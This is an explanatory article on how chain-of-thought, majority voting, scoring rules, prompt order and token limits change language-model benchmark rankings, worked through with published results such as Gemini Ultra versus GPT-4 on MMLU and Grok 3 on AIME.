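Even a rough range for B's gain from chain-of-thought is useful. Suppose A's measured lead is *M* and B's gain plausibly lies between *l* and *u*. If both models used chain-of-thought, A's lead would be between *M* − *u* and *M* − *l*. A is ahead if *M* is larger than *u*, and B is ahead if *M* is smaller than *l*. If *M* falls between *l* and *u*, we can't tell from the table which model is better.

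Sprague and colleagues ran every model on MMLU-Pro both with and without CoT, so their results can be used to test a comparison in which one CoT score is missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.4% with CoT, 16.0 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 57.4% without it. Across the 14 models, CoT raised scores by 0.3 to 19.7 points. If Gemini's CoT score were missing, adding those gains to its 57.4% would put Claude anywhere from 3.7 points behind to 15.7 points ahead. When both models used CoT, Claude led by about eight points. That result had to fall within the range because Gemini is one of the 14 models. On MMLU, where the average gain was 3.2 points, a 16-point lead would have been much stronger evidence that Claude was better.

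The range should come from similar models on the same benchmark, scored the same way, with some allowance for sampling error. B's gain also cannot exceed 100 − *D*(B), which is a useful limit when B already scores above 90%. The gain can be well below zero on knowledge exams, so zero is not a safe lower limit.

### Sixteen tables from one experiment

In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran four models on all 14,042 MMLU questions, with and without chain-of-thought. One of the four was Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Every prompt included five solved examples.

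| Model | Direct answer | CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.48% | 78.95% | −1.53 |
| Mixtral | 68.81% | 59.57% | −9.24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.75% | 70.07% | +2.32 |
| Gemini Pro | 65.22% | 62.09% | −3.13 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is either slightly behind Mixtral or far ahead of it, depending on which of them reasons.

| Models that reason | GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over Mixtral |
|---|---|
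| Neither | −1.06 |
| Only GPT-3.5 Turbo | +1.26 |
| Only Mixtral | +8.18 |
| Both | +10.50 |

The first two gaps are about as large as the margin of error, which is roughly ±1.1 points if the two models' mistakes are independent. The last gap is much larger than that.

These results also show how the bounds can fail. Someone who saw only GPT-3.5's CoT score and Mixtral's direct score might have assumed that CoT would add 0 to 6 points to Mixtral's score. That would put GPT-3.5 between 4.74 points behind and 1.26 points ahead. But CoT lowered Mixtral's score by 9.24 points, so GPT-3.5 led by 10.50. Assuming a change of −10 to 6 points would have covered the actual drop, but the resulting bounds would have been too wide to show which model was better.

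Akter and colleagues suggest that CoT lowered scores because MMLU mostly tests knowledge. Their scoring rules may also have contributed. For direct answers, they read only the first character of the output and marked the question wrong if it wasn't a valid letter. For CoT, they searched the response for an answer and recorded "C" if they found none. A failed extraction therefore scored zero for direct answers and about a quarter of a mark, on average, for CoT.

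That rule favours CoT, but it doesn't fully compensate for unreadable responses. Suppose Mixtral's readable CoT answers were as accurate as its direct ones, and a share *f* of its CoT responses had no readable answer. Its CoT score would be 68.81(1 − *f*) + 25*f*, which equals 59.57 when *f* is about 21%. Extraction failures at that rate would account for the whole drop.

Each of the four models can be run with or without chain-of-thought, so there are 16 possible results tables. GPT-4 Turbo ranks first in all of them, while Mixtral ranks second in four, third in four and last in eight. A reader who sees only one table can therefore rely on GPT-4 Turbo's rank but not on Mixtral's.

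### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) prominently claimed in *Introducing Gemini* that Gemini Ultra, the largest, scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the benchmark's creators put at 89.8%. The highest previous model score was GPT-4's 86.4%.

GPT-4's 86.4% came from a prompt with five examples, while Gemini Ultra's 90.04% came from 32 chains of thought per question and a selection rule called uncertainty routing. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) also contains the scores needed for fairer comparisons.

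| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline comparison: 32 routed samples against five examples | 90.04% | 86.4% | +3.64 |
| Five examples for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| One greedy answer without CoT, from the appendix | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| 32 samples for both, plain majority vote | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 |
| 32 samples for both, as in the main table | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |

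Gemini trails GPT-4 by 2.7 points when both models get five examples. Gemini's own method raises its score by 6.34 points, which produces the headline lead of 3.64 over GPT-4's five-example score. Using 32 samples raises GPT-4's score by only 0.89 points, so Gemini still leads by 2.75 when both models use them.

In uncertainty routing, the model writes 32 chains of thought. If enough of them agree, the system uses the majority answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gives without reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions.

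Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains end in B, the answer is B. If B gets 12 votes and A and C get 10 each, the system falls back on the direct answer, whereas a plain vote would have chosen B.

Google's reason for the rule is that chains can do worse than a direct answer when the model is inconsistent, and Gemini Ultra's scores support this. Routing replaces direct answers with the chains' vote only where the chains agree, which raises overall accuracy from 84.0% to 90.0%. Plain voting also replaces them where the chains disagree, which lowers accuracy to 85.0%, just one point above direct answering. If the chains disagreed on a fifth of the questions, for example, direct answers would have to be 25 points more accurate than the vote on that fifth to produce this 5-point drop.

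GPT-4 had no such problem. It rose from 84.2% to about 87.3% with plain voting, and routing added nothing further.

A Gemini system did score above 90% on MMLU, but in like-for-like comparisons Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 only when both used routing. GPT-4 led in all the others. Chatbot users normally get one response, not the result of 32 chains and a tuned threshold, so the five-example scores are probably closer to ordinary use.

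Google disclosed all of this in the technical report. The main results table gives both models' scores under both methods, and the appendix adds the plain vote. One version of Google's Gemini web page, which also announces Gemini 1.5, labels the 86.4% as a reported five-shot score, and a footnote says that earlier models' evaluations used different prompting techniques. But the page doesn't show that GPT-4 was ahead when both models had five examples.

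Gemini Pro, the mid-sized model, benefited more than Ultra, scoring 79.13% with eight routed samples and 71.8% with five examples in the same table. Only the higher score beats PaLM 2-L (78.4%), Claude 2 (78.5%) and Grok 1 (73.0%). The table lists PaLM 2-L and Grok 1 with five examples and Claude 2 with five-example CoT.

Google's results on MMMU, a college-level exam with images, show how easily a team can avoid an unequal comparison. Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt and 62.4% with a 32-sample vote, while GPT-4V scored 56.8% with one attempt. The technical report's text cites the 62.4% and a lead of more than five points. Pichai and Hassabis cite the 59.4%, which gives a lead of 2.6 points when both models get one attempt.

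### Grok 3 and the 64-sample vote

A similar argument broke out in February 2025 over a comparison in which all the models reasoned. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 30-problem AIME 2025 using "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which is a majority vote over 64 samples. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing this score with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort.

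| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not reported |

With one attempt each, o3-mini leads Grok 3 by 9.3 points and Grok 3 mini by 4.6. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's models, since Grok 3 mini leads on single attempts but Grok 3 leads with voting.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that xAI was following OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix disputes this. OpenAI had also reported voting scores next to single-attempt scores, but it used voting for its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with one attempt. xAI used voting for its new models, which gave them an advantage.

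xAI has a better defence than Babuschkin's. The announcement names the voting method next to the score, and xAI published the single-attempt scores too. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, also reports that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort on three other benchmarks without extra samples. These were AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The objection therefore applies to xAI's claim about AIME 2025 and not to everything it said about Grok 3.

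The same bounds apply here, with a voting gain in place of the CoT gain. Grok 3's score with voting is 6.7 points above o3-mini's score from a single attempt. Voting could raise o3-mini's score by at most 13.4 points, to 100%, so if voting doesn't lower that score, Grok 3 could be anywhere from 6.7 points ahead to 6.7 behind. If o3-mini gained as much as Grok 3 mini did (8.8 points), it would score 95.4% and lead by about two points, which is less than one problem. Others in the dispute argued that a fair comparison would also have to account for the compute each model used.

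The same problem can occur with multiple-choice exams. Right after the AIME result, xAI reports that Grok 3 scored 84.6% on GPQA but does not restate the method. A table further down lists a score of 75.4% with reasoning turned off. Readers cannot tell from the text whether the 9.2-point difference comes from reasoning alone or partly from a vote.

### How models get chosen for reasoning

The models that get the extra compute are rarely a random selection, and the reason for choosing them affects what the results can show.

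Cost is the most obvious reason to run only some models with chain-of-thought. Akter and colleagues decided against majority voting because it "significantly increases cost and may not be feasible in many scenarios". At the prices they list, output cost $30 per million tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and $0.60 for Mixtral. If each chain takes 200 tokens, one chain per MMLU question costs about $84 for GPT-4 Turbo and $1.70 for Mixtral, and 32 chains per question cost about $2,700 and $54. An evaluator with $200 could have run a 32-sample vote on Mixtral but not on GPT-4 Turbo. Akter and colleagues left voting out for all four models, which kept their results comparable.

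Access also affects which models evaluators can test both with and without chain-of-thought. Google ran 32 samples on GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service, but its MMLU results include only one score for each of six other models. With some current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, evaluators can't get a true direct score because they can't turn the reasoning off.

Evaluators may also pick the strongest models to see how high scores can go. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 800 short Python functions. The models had to predict a function's output from its input, or find an input that would produce a given output. Gu and colleagues ran CoT on only four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Code Llama, an open model from Meta. They don't explain the choice in the main text, but money was probably a factor. They took 100 samples per problem from the open models and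 10 from the GPT models, and they cite budget constraints as a reason for trying only two sampling temperatures.

| Task | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, CoT | Best open models, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an input | 67% | 74.8% | 47% |
| Predict the output | 63% | 81.9% | 44% |

On output prediction, GPT-4 leads the best open models by 19 points when all of them answer directly, and by about 38 points when only GPT-4 uses chain-of-thought (CoT). It is hard to guess how much of that lead would remain if the open models used CoT too, because its effect varied among the other three models tested with it. CoT helped Code Llama 34B on both tasks, GPT-3.5 only on output prediction, and Code Llama 13B on neither, while GPT-4 gained far more than any of them. DeepSeek Coder 33B, which beat Code Llama 34B on output prediction with direct answers, has no CoT score.

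When stronger models gain more from CoT, running it only on the strongest widens the differences between models in a table and exaggerates how much reasoning helps a typical model. Running it only on the models that need the least compute can narrow those differences, because weaker models may then catch up with stronger ones that answered directly.

Developers also have a reason to give the extra compute to their own models. They have usually tried many settings on those models already, while for rivals they may have only a published score. The comparison can therefore favour their own product even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

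### Reporting the better of two scores

A further bias appears when an evaluator runs some models both with and without CoT and reports the higher score for each. This can raise a model's reported score above its direct score but never lower it, and models run only without CoT have no second score to choose from.

This inflates scores even if reasoning makes no real difference. Suppose the two conditions are equally accurate in the long run, and the difference between their measured scores has a standard deviation of *s*. Reporting the higher score then adds an average of

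*s* / √(2π) ≈ 0.4*s*.

If a model gets 10% of questions right only with CoT and another 10% right only without it, *s* is about 3.2 points on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions. Choosing the higher of the two scores would then add about 1.3 points on average. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, it would add 0.15 points. The bias grows with each additional prompt or setting the evaluator tries.

Reporting each model's better score is more defensible if every model has been run both with and without chain-of-thought. It measures how well each model does with a prompt that suits it. In Akter and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 Turbo would score 70.07% and Mixtral 68.81%, a gap of 1.26 points. To remove the gain that comes from picking the higher score by chance, an evaluator can choose each model's condition on separate validation questions, as Google did for its routing thresholds, and report the score on the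 test questions.

Selecting the best score can also favour a developer's rivals. Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest* describes xAI's 2026 launch table for Grok 4.6. According to a footnote to the table, xAI used the best self-reported or public score for each competitor. Competitors had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks. This method holds the new model to a tougher standard than comparing it with weak direct scores for its rivals would. However, the scores may come from different prompts, effort settings and numbers of attempts, so small gaps in the table mean little.

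### When the scoring method changes too

Running CoT usually changes how the evaluator scores the answer as well as what the model writes. Many evaluations score direct answers by log-likelihood and CoT answers by generate-and-parse. The apparent gain then has two parts:

apparent gain = CoT gain under one scoring method + effect of changing the method.

Verma measured how large the second part can be by running one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions under four configurations.

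| Scoring method | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generate and parse | Chat format, no examples | 77.20% |
| Generate and parse | Chat format, five examples | 75.20% |
| Log-likelihood of the options | Plain text, five examples | 75.80% |
| Log-likelihood of the letter in first position | Chat format | 21.10% |

The first three configurations agree to within 2 points. In the fourth, the software compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply, but in the chat format the model didn't reliably begin with its answer. An evaluator who scored direct answers this way but parsed the CoT responses could record a gain of more than 50 points that had nothing to do with reasoning.

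A score of 21.1% on a four-option exam is suspiciously low, since guessing would give about 25%. Smaller errors are harder to notice. Verma compared generation with log-likelihood scoring in the chat format on other models and found a gap of 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. A spurious gain of 12.6 points could easily be mistaken for a real one. Even the 2-point spread among the three working configurations is more than half the average CoT gain that Sprague and colleagues measured on MMLU.

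The solved examples in the prompt can matter as much as the scoring method. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five MMLU examples in five orders, and its accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The source's original order gave the lowest score. Evaluators often take their direct prompt from one place and their CoT prompt from another, as Akter and colleagues did, so the two prompts may differ in more than the reasoning.

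Matching labels don't guarantee matching conditions either. Google and Akter and colleagues both compared Gemini Pro with a version of GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

| Comparison | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: eight routed samples against five examples | 79.13% | 70% | +9.1 |
| Google: five examples for both | 71.8% | 70% | +1.8 |
| Akter and colleagues: five examples for both | 65.22% | 67.75% | −2.5 |
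| Akter and colleagues: CoT for both | 62.09% | 70.07% | −8.0 |

Using the same number of examples for both models removes most of the lead in Google's figures, and rerunning both with the same prompts and scoring software reverses it. Akter and colleagues attribute their lower scores to differences in prompts, though the model versions may also have differed.

### What a partial run can support

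Some questions can be answered without running every model with CoT. To find out whether CoT helps on a new benchmark, an evaluator needs results with and without it for a few varied models. Gu and colleagues mainly use their CoT results this way. They compare each of the four models' scores with and without CoT, and the spread of gains was useful even without CoT results for the other 16 models.

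A partial run can also show that a benchmark is still difficult. GPT-4 failed on about a fifth of CRUXEval's output predictions even with CoT, so none of the 20 models came close to a perfect score under the conditions tested. One high score also proves that some system can reach it, whatever method the other models used.

Some comparisons between models also remain valid. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's direct score is 10.41 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo's CoT score. CoT would have to lower GPT-4 Turbo's score by more than that to reverse the order, but it lowered the score by only 1.53 points.

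A comparison is often convincing too when the winner had the worse conditions, as in OpenAI's use of o1's vote. But this assumes that the extra compute would not have hurt the winner. Mixtral's direct score is 6.72 points higher than Gemini Pro's CoT score, but Gemini Pro leads by 2.52 points when both use CoT.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| CoT helps model A on this benchmark | Both conditions for A, scored the same way |
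| A score of 90% is possible | One run that reaches it, with the method stated |
| A beats B when both answer directly | Direct scores for both |
| A beats B when both reason | CoT scores for both, or a lead larger than any plausible gain for B |
| CoT helps models in general by a certain amount | Both conditions for a representative set of models |

When one model is run with chain-of-thought (CoT) and another answers directly, their scores can't reliably rank them if the gap is smaller than the uncertainty about how much CoT would have raised the second model's score. In that case, the evaluator can rank all the models on their direct scores and list the CoT scores separately, or run every model with CoT on the same smaller sample of questions.

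## Choosing equal terms for models that reason at different lengths

Letting every model reason avoids the bias of a table that mixes results with and without reasoning, but the comparison can still be lopsided if one model writes 2,000 tokens per question and another writes 10,000. An evaluator has to decide whether to give both models the same generation limit, match the tokens used, the money spent, or the time taken, or let each model use whichever setting works best for it. The choice affects what the comparison measures and can change which model scores higher.

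### Two invented models, five comparisons

Suppose two models take the same exam. Model S writes short traces, costs $20 per million output tokens and generates 100 tokens per second. Model L writes long traces, costs $4 per million output tokens and generates 250 tokens per second. The table shows their results at different effort settings, with no traces cut off. Costs exclude prompts.

| Model and setting | Mean output tokens | Accuracy | Cost per question | Time per question |
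|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, high | 2,000 | 82% | 4 cents | 20 seconds |
| S, max | 6,000 | 84% | 12 cents | 60 seconds |
| L, low | 2,000 | 75% | 0.8 cents | 8 seconds |
| L, medium | 5,000 | 82% | 2 cents | 20 seconds |
| L, high | 10,000 | 88% | 4 cents | 40 seconds |
| L, max | 25,000 | 91% | 10 cents | 100 seconds |

Suppose also that, at high effort, a 4,096-token generation limit cuts off 5% of S's responses and 70% of L's, and that the evaluator counts the cut-off responses as wrong.

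| What is equal | S | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation limit of 4,096 tokens, both at high | 78% | 28% | S leads by 50 |
| Generation limit too high to matter, both at high | 82% | 88% | L leads by 6 |
| Tokens used (2,000) | 82% | 75% | S leads by 7 |
| Money (4 cents) | 82% | 88% | L leads by 6 |
| Time (20 seconds) | 82% | 82% | Tie |
| Each model's best setting | 84% | 91% | L leads by 7 |

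Giving both models the same generation limit shows which would do better in a product that stops every response at that length. A low limit favours models that write short traces. A very high limit lets L write five times as much as S, so it favours models that gain from writing at length. Forcing an answer from unfinished responses would shrink the 50-point gap but wouldn't remove its cause.

Comparing models at the same number of tokens used shows which is more accurate for a given length of output, and it favours models whose accuracy rises early. The evaluator has to find settings with similar average lengths, or estimate a score between two settings. Tokens are also an imperfect unit, because models split text into tokens differently and each token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

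Comparing accuracy for the same money suits someone with a fixed budget, and it favours cheap models. The evaluator has to use measured bills, since list prices can be misleading. The result also goes out of date when prices change. If L's price doubled to $8, then 4 cents would buy only 5,000 tokens, and the two models would tie.

Giving models equal time matters when a person is waiting for the answer. But it favours models that run on fast hardware, so it measures the service as much as the model. The September 2026 *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, shows that differences between models can be large. It lists each model's accuracy next to its price, token use and response time.

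| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% | 7,690 | 66 seconds | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.20% | 4,840 | 58 seconds | $20 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.70% | 8,380 | 209 seconds | $6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.44% | 8,370 | 20 seconds | $3.75 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 93.69% | 13,760 | 267 seconds | $6 |

These accuracies differ by less than two points, or about three questions out of 198, so ranking the models by accuracy is close to meaningless here. The differences in time and price are meaningful. Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote almost exactly the same amount and scored almost the same, but Grok took ten times as long.

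Comparing each model at its best setting shows how capable the models are when cost doesn't matter, but it favours models with an expensive top setting and developers who have had time to find their model's best setting. The top setting doesn't always score highest. On GPQA-Diamond, Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort and 96.1% at max, though a gap that small could easily be chance.

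### Four models at seven generation limits

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested how much a model ranking depends on the generation limit. They ran four open models on 2,017 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question at seven limits, doubling from 64 tokens to 4,096, for 56,476 runs in total. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final line containing "####" and the answer. They used greedy decoding and counted responses that hit the limit before giving an answer as wrong.

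The table shows the two best models at four of the limits. The last column comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. It tests whether those questions split between the two models more unevenly than chance would explain.

| Benchmark | Limit | First | Second | Significance of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | *p* < 0.001 |
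| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 76.6% | not significant |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% | *p* < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | *p* < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama-3 8B, 13.5% | *p* < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | Llama-3.3 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0% | *p* < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | *p* < 0.001 |
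| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | Llama-3.3 70B, 67.1% | not significant |
| GPQA-Diamond | 256 | Llama-3 8B, 7.1% | Llama-3.3 70B, 4.5% | not significant |
| GPQA-Diamond | 512 | Llama-3 8B, 21.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 13.6% | *p* < 0.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | *p* < 0.01 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | Llama-3.3 70B, 50.0% | not significant |

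Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that rankings reverse on all three benchmarks with *p* < 0.01, but their table supports a significant reversal only on GSM8K. A significant reversal requires one model to be clearly ahead at one limit and clearly behind at another. On MATH-500, Llama-3.3 70B was clearly ahead at three limits, but GPT-OSS 20B's lead at 4,096 tokens could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model's lead at 512 tokens (*p* ≈ 0.03) would not be significant after correcting for the 12 comparisons in the table.

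More seriously, Llama-3 8B's leading score was below chance. It got 21.2%, or 42 of 198 questions, while random guessing would get about 49 right. The top score at 256 tokens, 7.1%, is only 14 questions. At these limits, first place almost certainly went to the model that most often produced an answer within the limit, so it is no evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model knows more science than a 70-billion-parameter one.

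Badly formatted answers can also cause scores this low, such as the 13% to 15% that Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, measured on GPQA-Diamond for three older models.

### Removing the unfinished responses

Qwen-3 32B writes a long trace before it answers, and 59.7% of its GPQA-Diamond responses were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.3 70B. Unfinished responses counted as wrong, so Qwen could not have scored above 40.3%, which was too low for first or second place.

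Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore repeated the comparison on questions that all four models had finished. At 4,096 tokens, this left 1,264 GSM8K questions, on which GPT-OSS 20B beat Qwen by 95.9% to 93.2% (*p* < 0.001). It left 71 GPQA-Diamond questions, on which GPT-OSS led by 85.9% to 64.8% (*p* < 0.01). On MATH-500, GPT-OSS led on the full set, but Qwen led on the shared questions with 86.7%.

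The shared questions are much easier than the rest. GPT-OSS got 61 of the 71 shared GPQA-Diamond questions right (86%) and 101 of all 198, so it got 40 of the other 127 (31%). The comparison is fair to both models on those 71 questions, but it can't show which would score higher on the whole exam if Qwen had room to finish.

It also can't confirm that rankings reverse for reasons other than truncation. That would require one model to lead on finished questions at a low limit and another to lead at a high limit. Too few questions are finished at the lowest limits for a reliable comparison, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson's main results for finished questions all come from a limit of 4,096 tokens.

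Some of the GSM8K scores also look too low. Llama-3.3 70B levelled off at about 78%, and Llama-3 8B, which the appendix identifies as Llama 3.1 8B, at 67%. In Sprague and colleagues' CoT tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.4% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.1%. The most likely explanation is that the parser missed answers without the "####" marker. Verma found the same fault with this parsing rule. If Llama-3.3 70B actually gets about 95% right, GPT-OSS's large lead over it at high limits disappears, and so does the clearest reversal in the study.

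One GSM8K reversal remains after this correction. At 256 tokens, Llama-3 8B beat Qwen-3 32B by about 42% to 8%. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen led by about 92% to 67%, and would still lead if Llama had scored the 85.4% that Sprague and colleagues measured. A low enough token limit can therefore put a weaker model well ahead of a stronger one that writes more.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also calculate that picking the right model for each GPQA-Diamond question at 4,096 tokens would score 27.8 points more than the best single model. Much of that gain could be luck, because if four models guessed at random on a four-option exam, each would score 25%, but at least one would be right on 68% of the questions. The program they trained to choose a model averaged 22.9% on GPQA-Diamond over the seven token limits, slightly less than the 23.4% from always using GPT-OSS 20B.

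### Finished answers that turned wrong

The study's other main claim is that raising the token limit can make a model get a question wrong that it had answered correctly. Even after Guedes de Souza and Panisson excluded unfinished responses, between 3% and 19% of questions went from right to wrong at some higher limit, depending on the model and benchmark. They call this overthinking and suggest that the extra tokens derail correct reasoning.

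Extra tokens can't have derailed a response that had already finished. The prompts in the appendix don't mention the token limit, so under greedy decoding a response that ends after 400 tokens should be the same at every higher limit.

The table counts the cases where a finished right answer became a finished wrong one at a higher limit. Something besides the limit must have changed between those runs, possibly the service running the model. According to the appendix, Guedes de Souza and Panisson sent the questions to commercial services, and they used more than one service for two of the models.

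| Model | Services | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Groq, Cerebras, SambaNova | 550 | 88 | 74 | 712 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Together.ai | 159 | 93 | 45 | 297 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Together.ai | 46 | 52 | 8 | 106 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Groq, SambaNova | 65 | 9 | 4 | 78 |

These are probably counts of pairs of limits, as the main text describes them, so a question that was right at 512 tokens and wrong at the next three limits would count three times. The original caption describes them as numbers of questions, but 550 questions would be 42% of GSM8K, far more than the highest rate the study reports for any model and benchmark.

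Llama-3 8B ran on three services and accounts for 60% of the cases. Llama-3.3 70B ran on only one and still has 297 cases, so switching services can't explain all of them. A single service can also answer the same prompt differently at different times. The way it groups requests affects rounding in the model's calculations, and one changed token can change the rest of the response.

Variation between services is common. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different services, and the service affected every model's score. Some services returned empty or cut-off responses before reaching the limit. Others, including Cerebras, applied a lower limit than the one requested. These results make serving variation a plausible cause of the changed answers but don't prove it, because Epoch AI didn't test most of the models in the ranking study.

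Random variation would explain just as well two findings that Guedes de Souza and Panisson offer in support of overthinking. Most of the changes happened at limits of 1,024 tokens or more, where there are more finished responses to change. Only 6% to 14% of the affected questions were affected for more than one model, as one would expect if the changes had little to do with the questions.

Running each question twice at the same limit would show whether the limit causes the changes in answers. If as many answers change between two runs at 4,096 tokens as between runs at 1,024 and 4,096, the limit isn't the cause. Verma saw only one such change when raising the limit for Qwen3-8B over the same range. Cutting one long response at each limit, as in the earlier calibration procedure, avoids variation between runs.

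### Crossing curves at realistic lengths

A limit of 4,096 tokens is short for a current reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI dropped services that could not provide that many. An evaluator could ignore the effect of token limits on rankings if it appeared only at limits far below 32,000.

Model rankings also change at much higher limits. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tested four models on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. They allowed 64,000 tokens per response for DeepSeek-R1 and 120,000 for Qwen3-235B and the two gpt-oss models, then measured the effect of lower limits. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B did better at low limits, but the gpt-oss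 models overtook them at high ones. Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens, while the other three were still improving at their highest limits.

Samadi and colleagues generated 5,000 solutions to each part of each problem and counted only the best one. The curves therefore show what a model can reach in thousands of attempts, which may differ from how it does in one. Qwen3-235B beat gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1 when each had few attempts, but gained less than they did from additional attempts.

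Changing the effort setting can also change how models compare on multiple-choice questions. In Sun and colleagues' GPQA-Diamond results, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 6.8 points when both ran at low effort. At the highest setting tested for each, Kimi K3 led by 1.2 points. That lead is small enough to be chance, but the disappearance of the 6.8-point gap is less likely to be.

Differences between generations of models can also depend on the budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. These totals include the prompts and everything else the model reads, so they are not comparable with limits on output alone. The table shows how much accuracy rose between the largest budget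 commonly used for each benchmark and the study's budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, total tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
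| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. A low budget would therefore have understated the gap between the newer and older models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, so that readers see a curve for each generation instead of a single score.

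McFadyen and colleagues' scoring makes the gains larger than they would be under normal exam scoring. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and got credit if any of them was right. In half of the runs, it also received feedback on whether each answer was correct, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. Under this rule, a model could get full marks on a four-option exam by trying every letter. They removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam before running it.

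### What evaluators do now

Artificial Analysis allows non-reasoning models up to 16,384 output tokens and reasoning models the maximum that each developer states. It describes its tests as standardised, and the prompts and grading are, but a reasoning model with a higher maximum can produce longer responses. Few responses should reach limits this high, so the main remaining difference is effort. Artificial Analysis lists effort settings as separate entries with their costs, so readers can compare models at equal cost or at each model's best setting.

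The default sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, also differs. It is 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value.

On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI uses a zero-shot CoT prompt and each service's default temperature. It runs most models 16 times and publishes the responses with their token counts. Its results can differ a lot from those developers report. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with an uncertainty of three points. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in settings, but often can't identify which ones because many evaluators don't publish their prompt and temperature.

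Epoch AI gives every model the same generation limit of 1,000,000 tokens on FrontierMath, where models can run code. Once a model reaches 660,000 tokens, the software makes it submit an answer in its next message. Both thresholds are in the prompt, so the model can plan for them.

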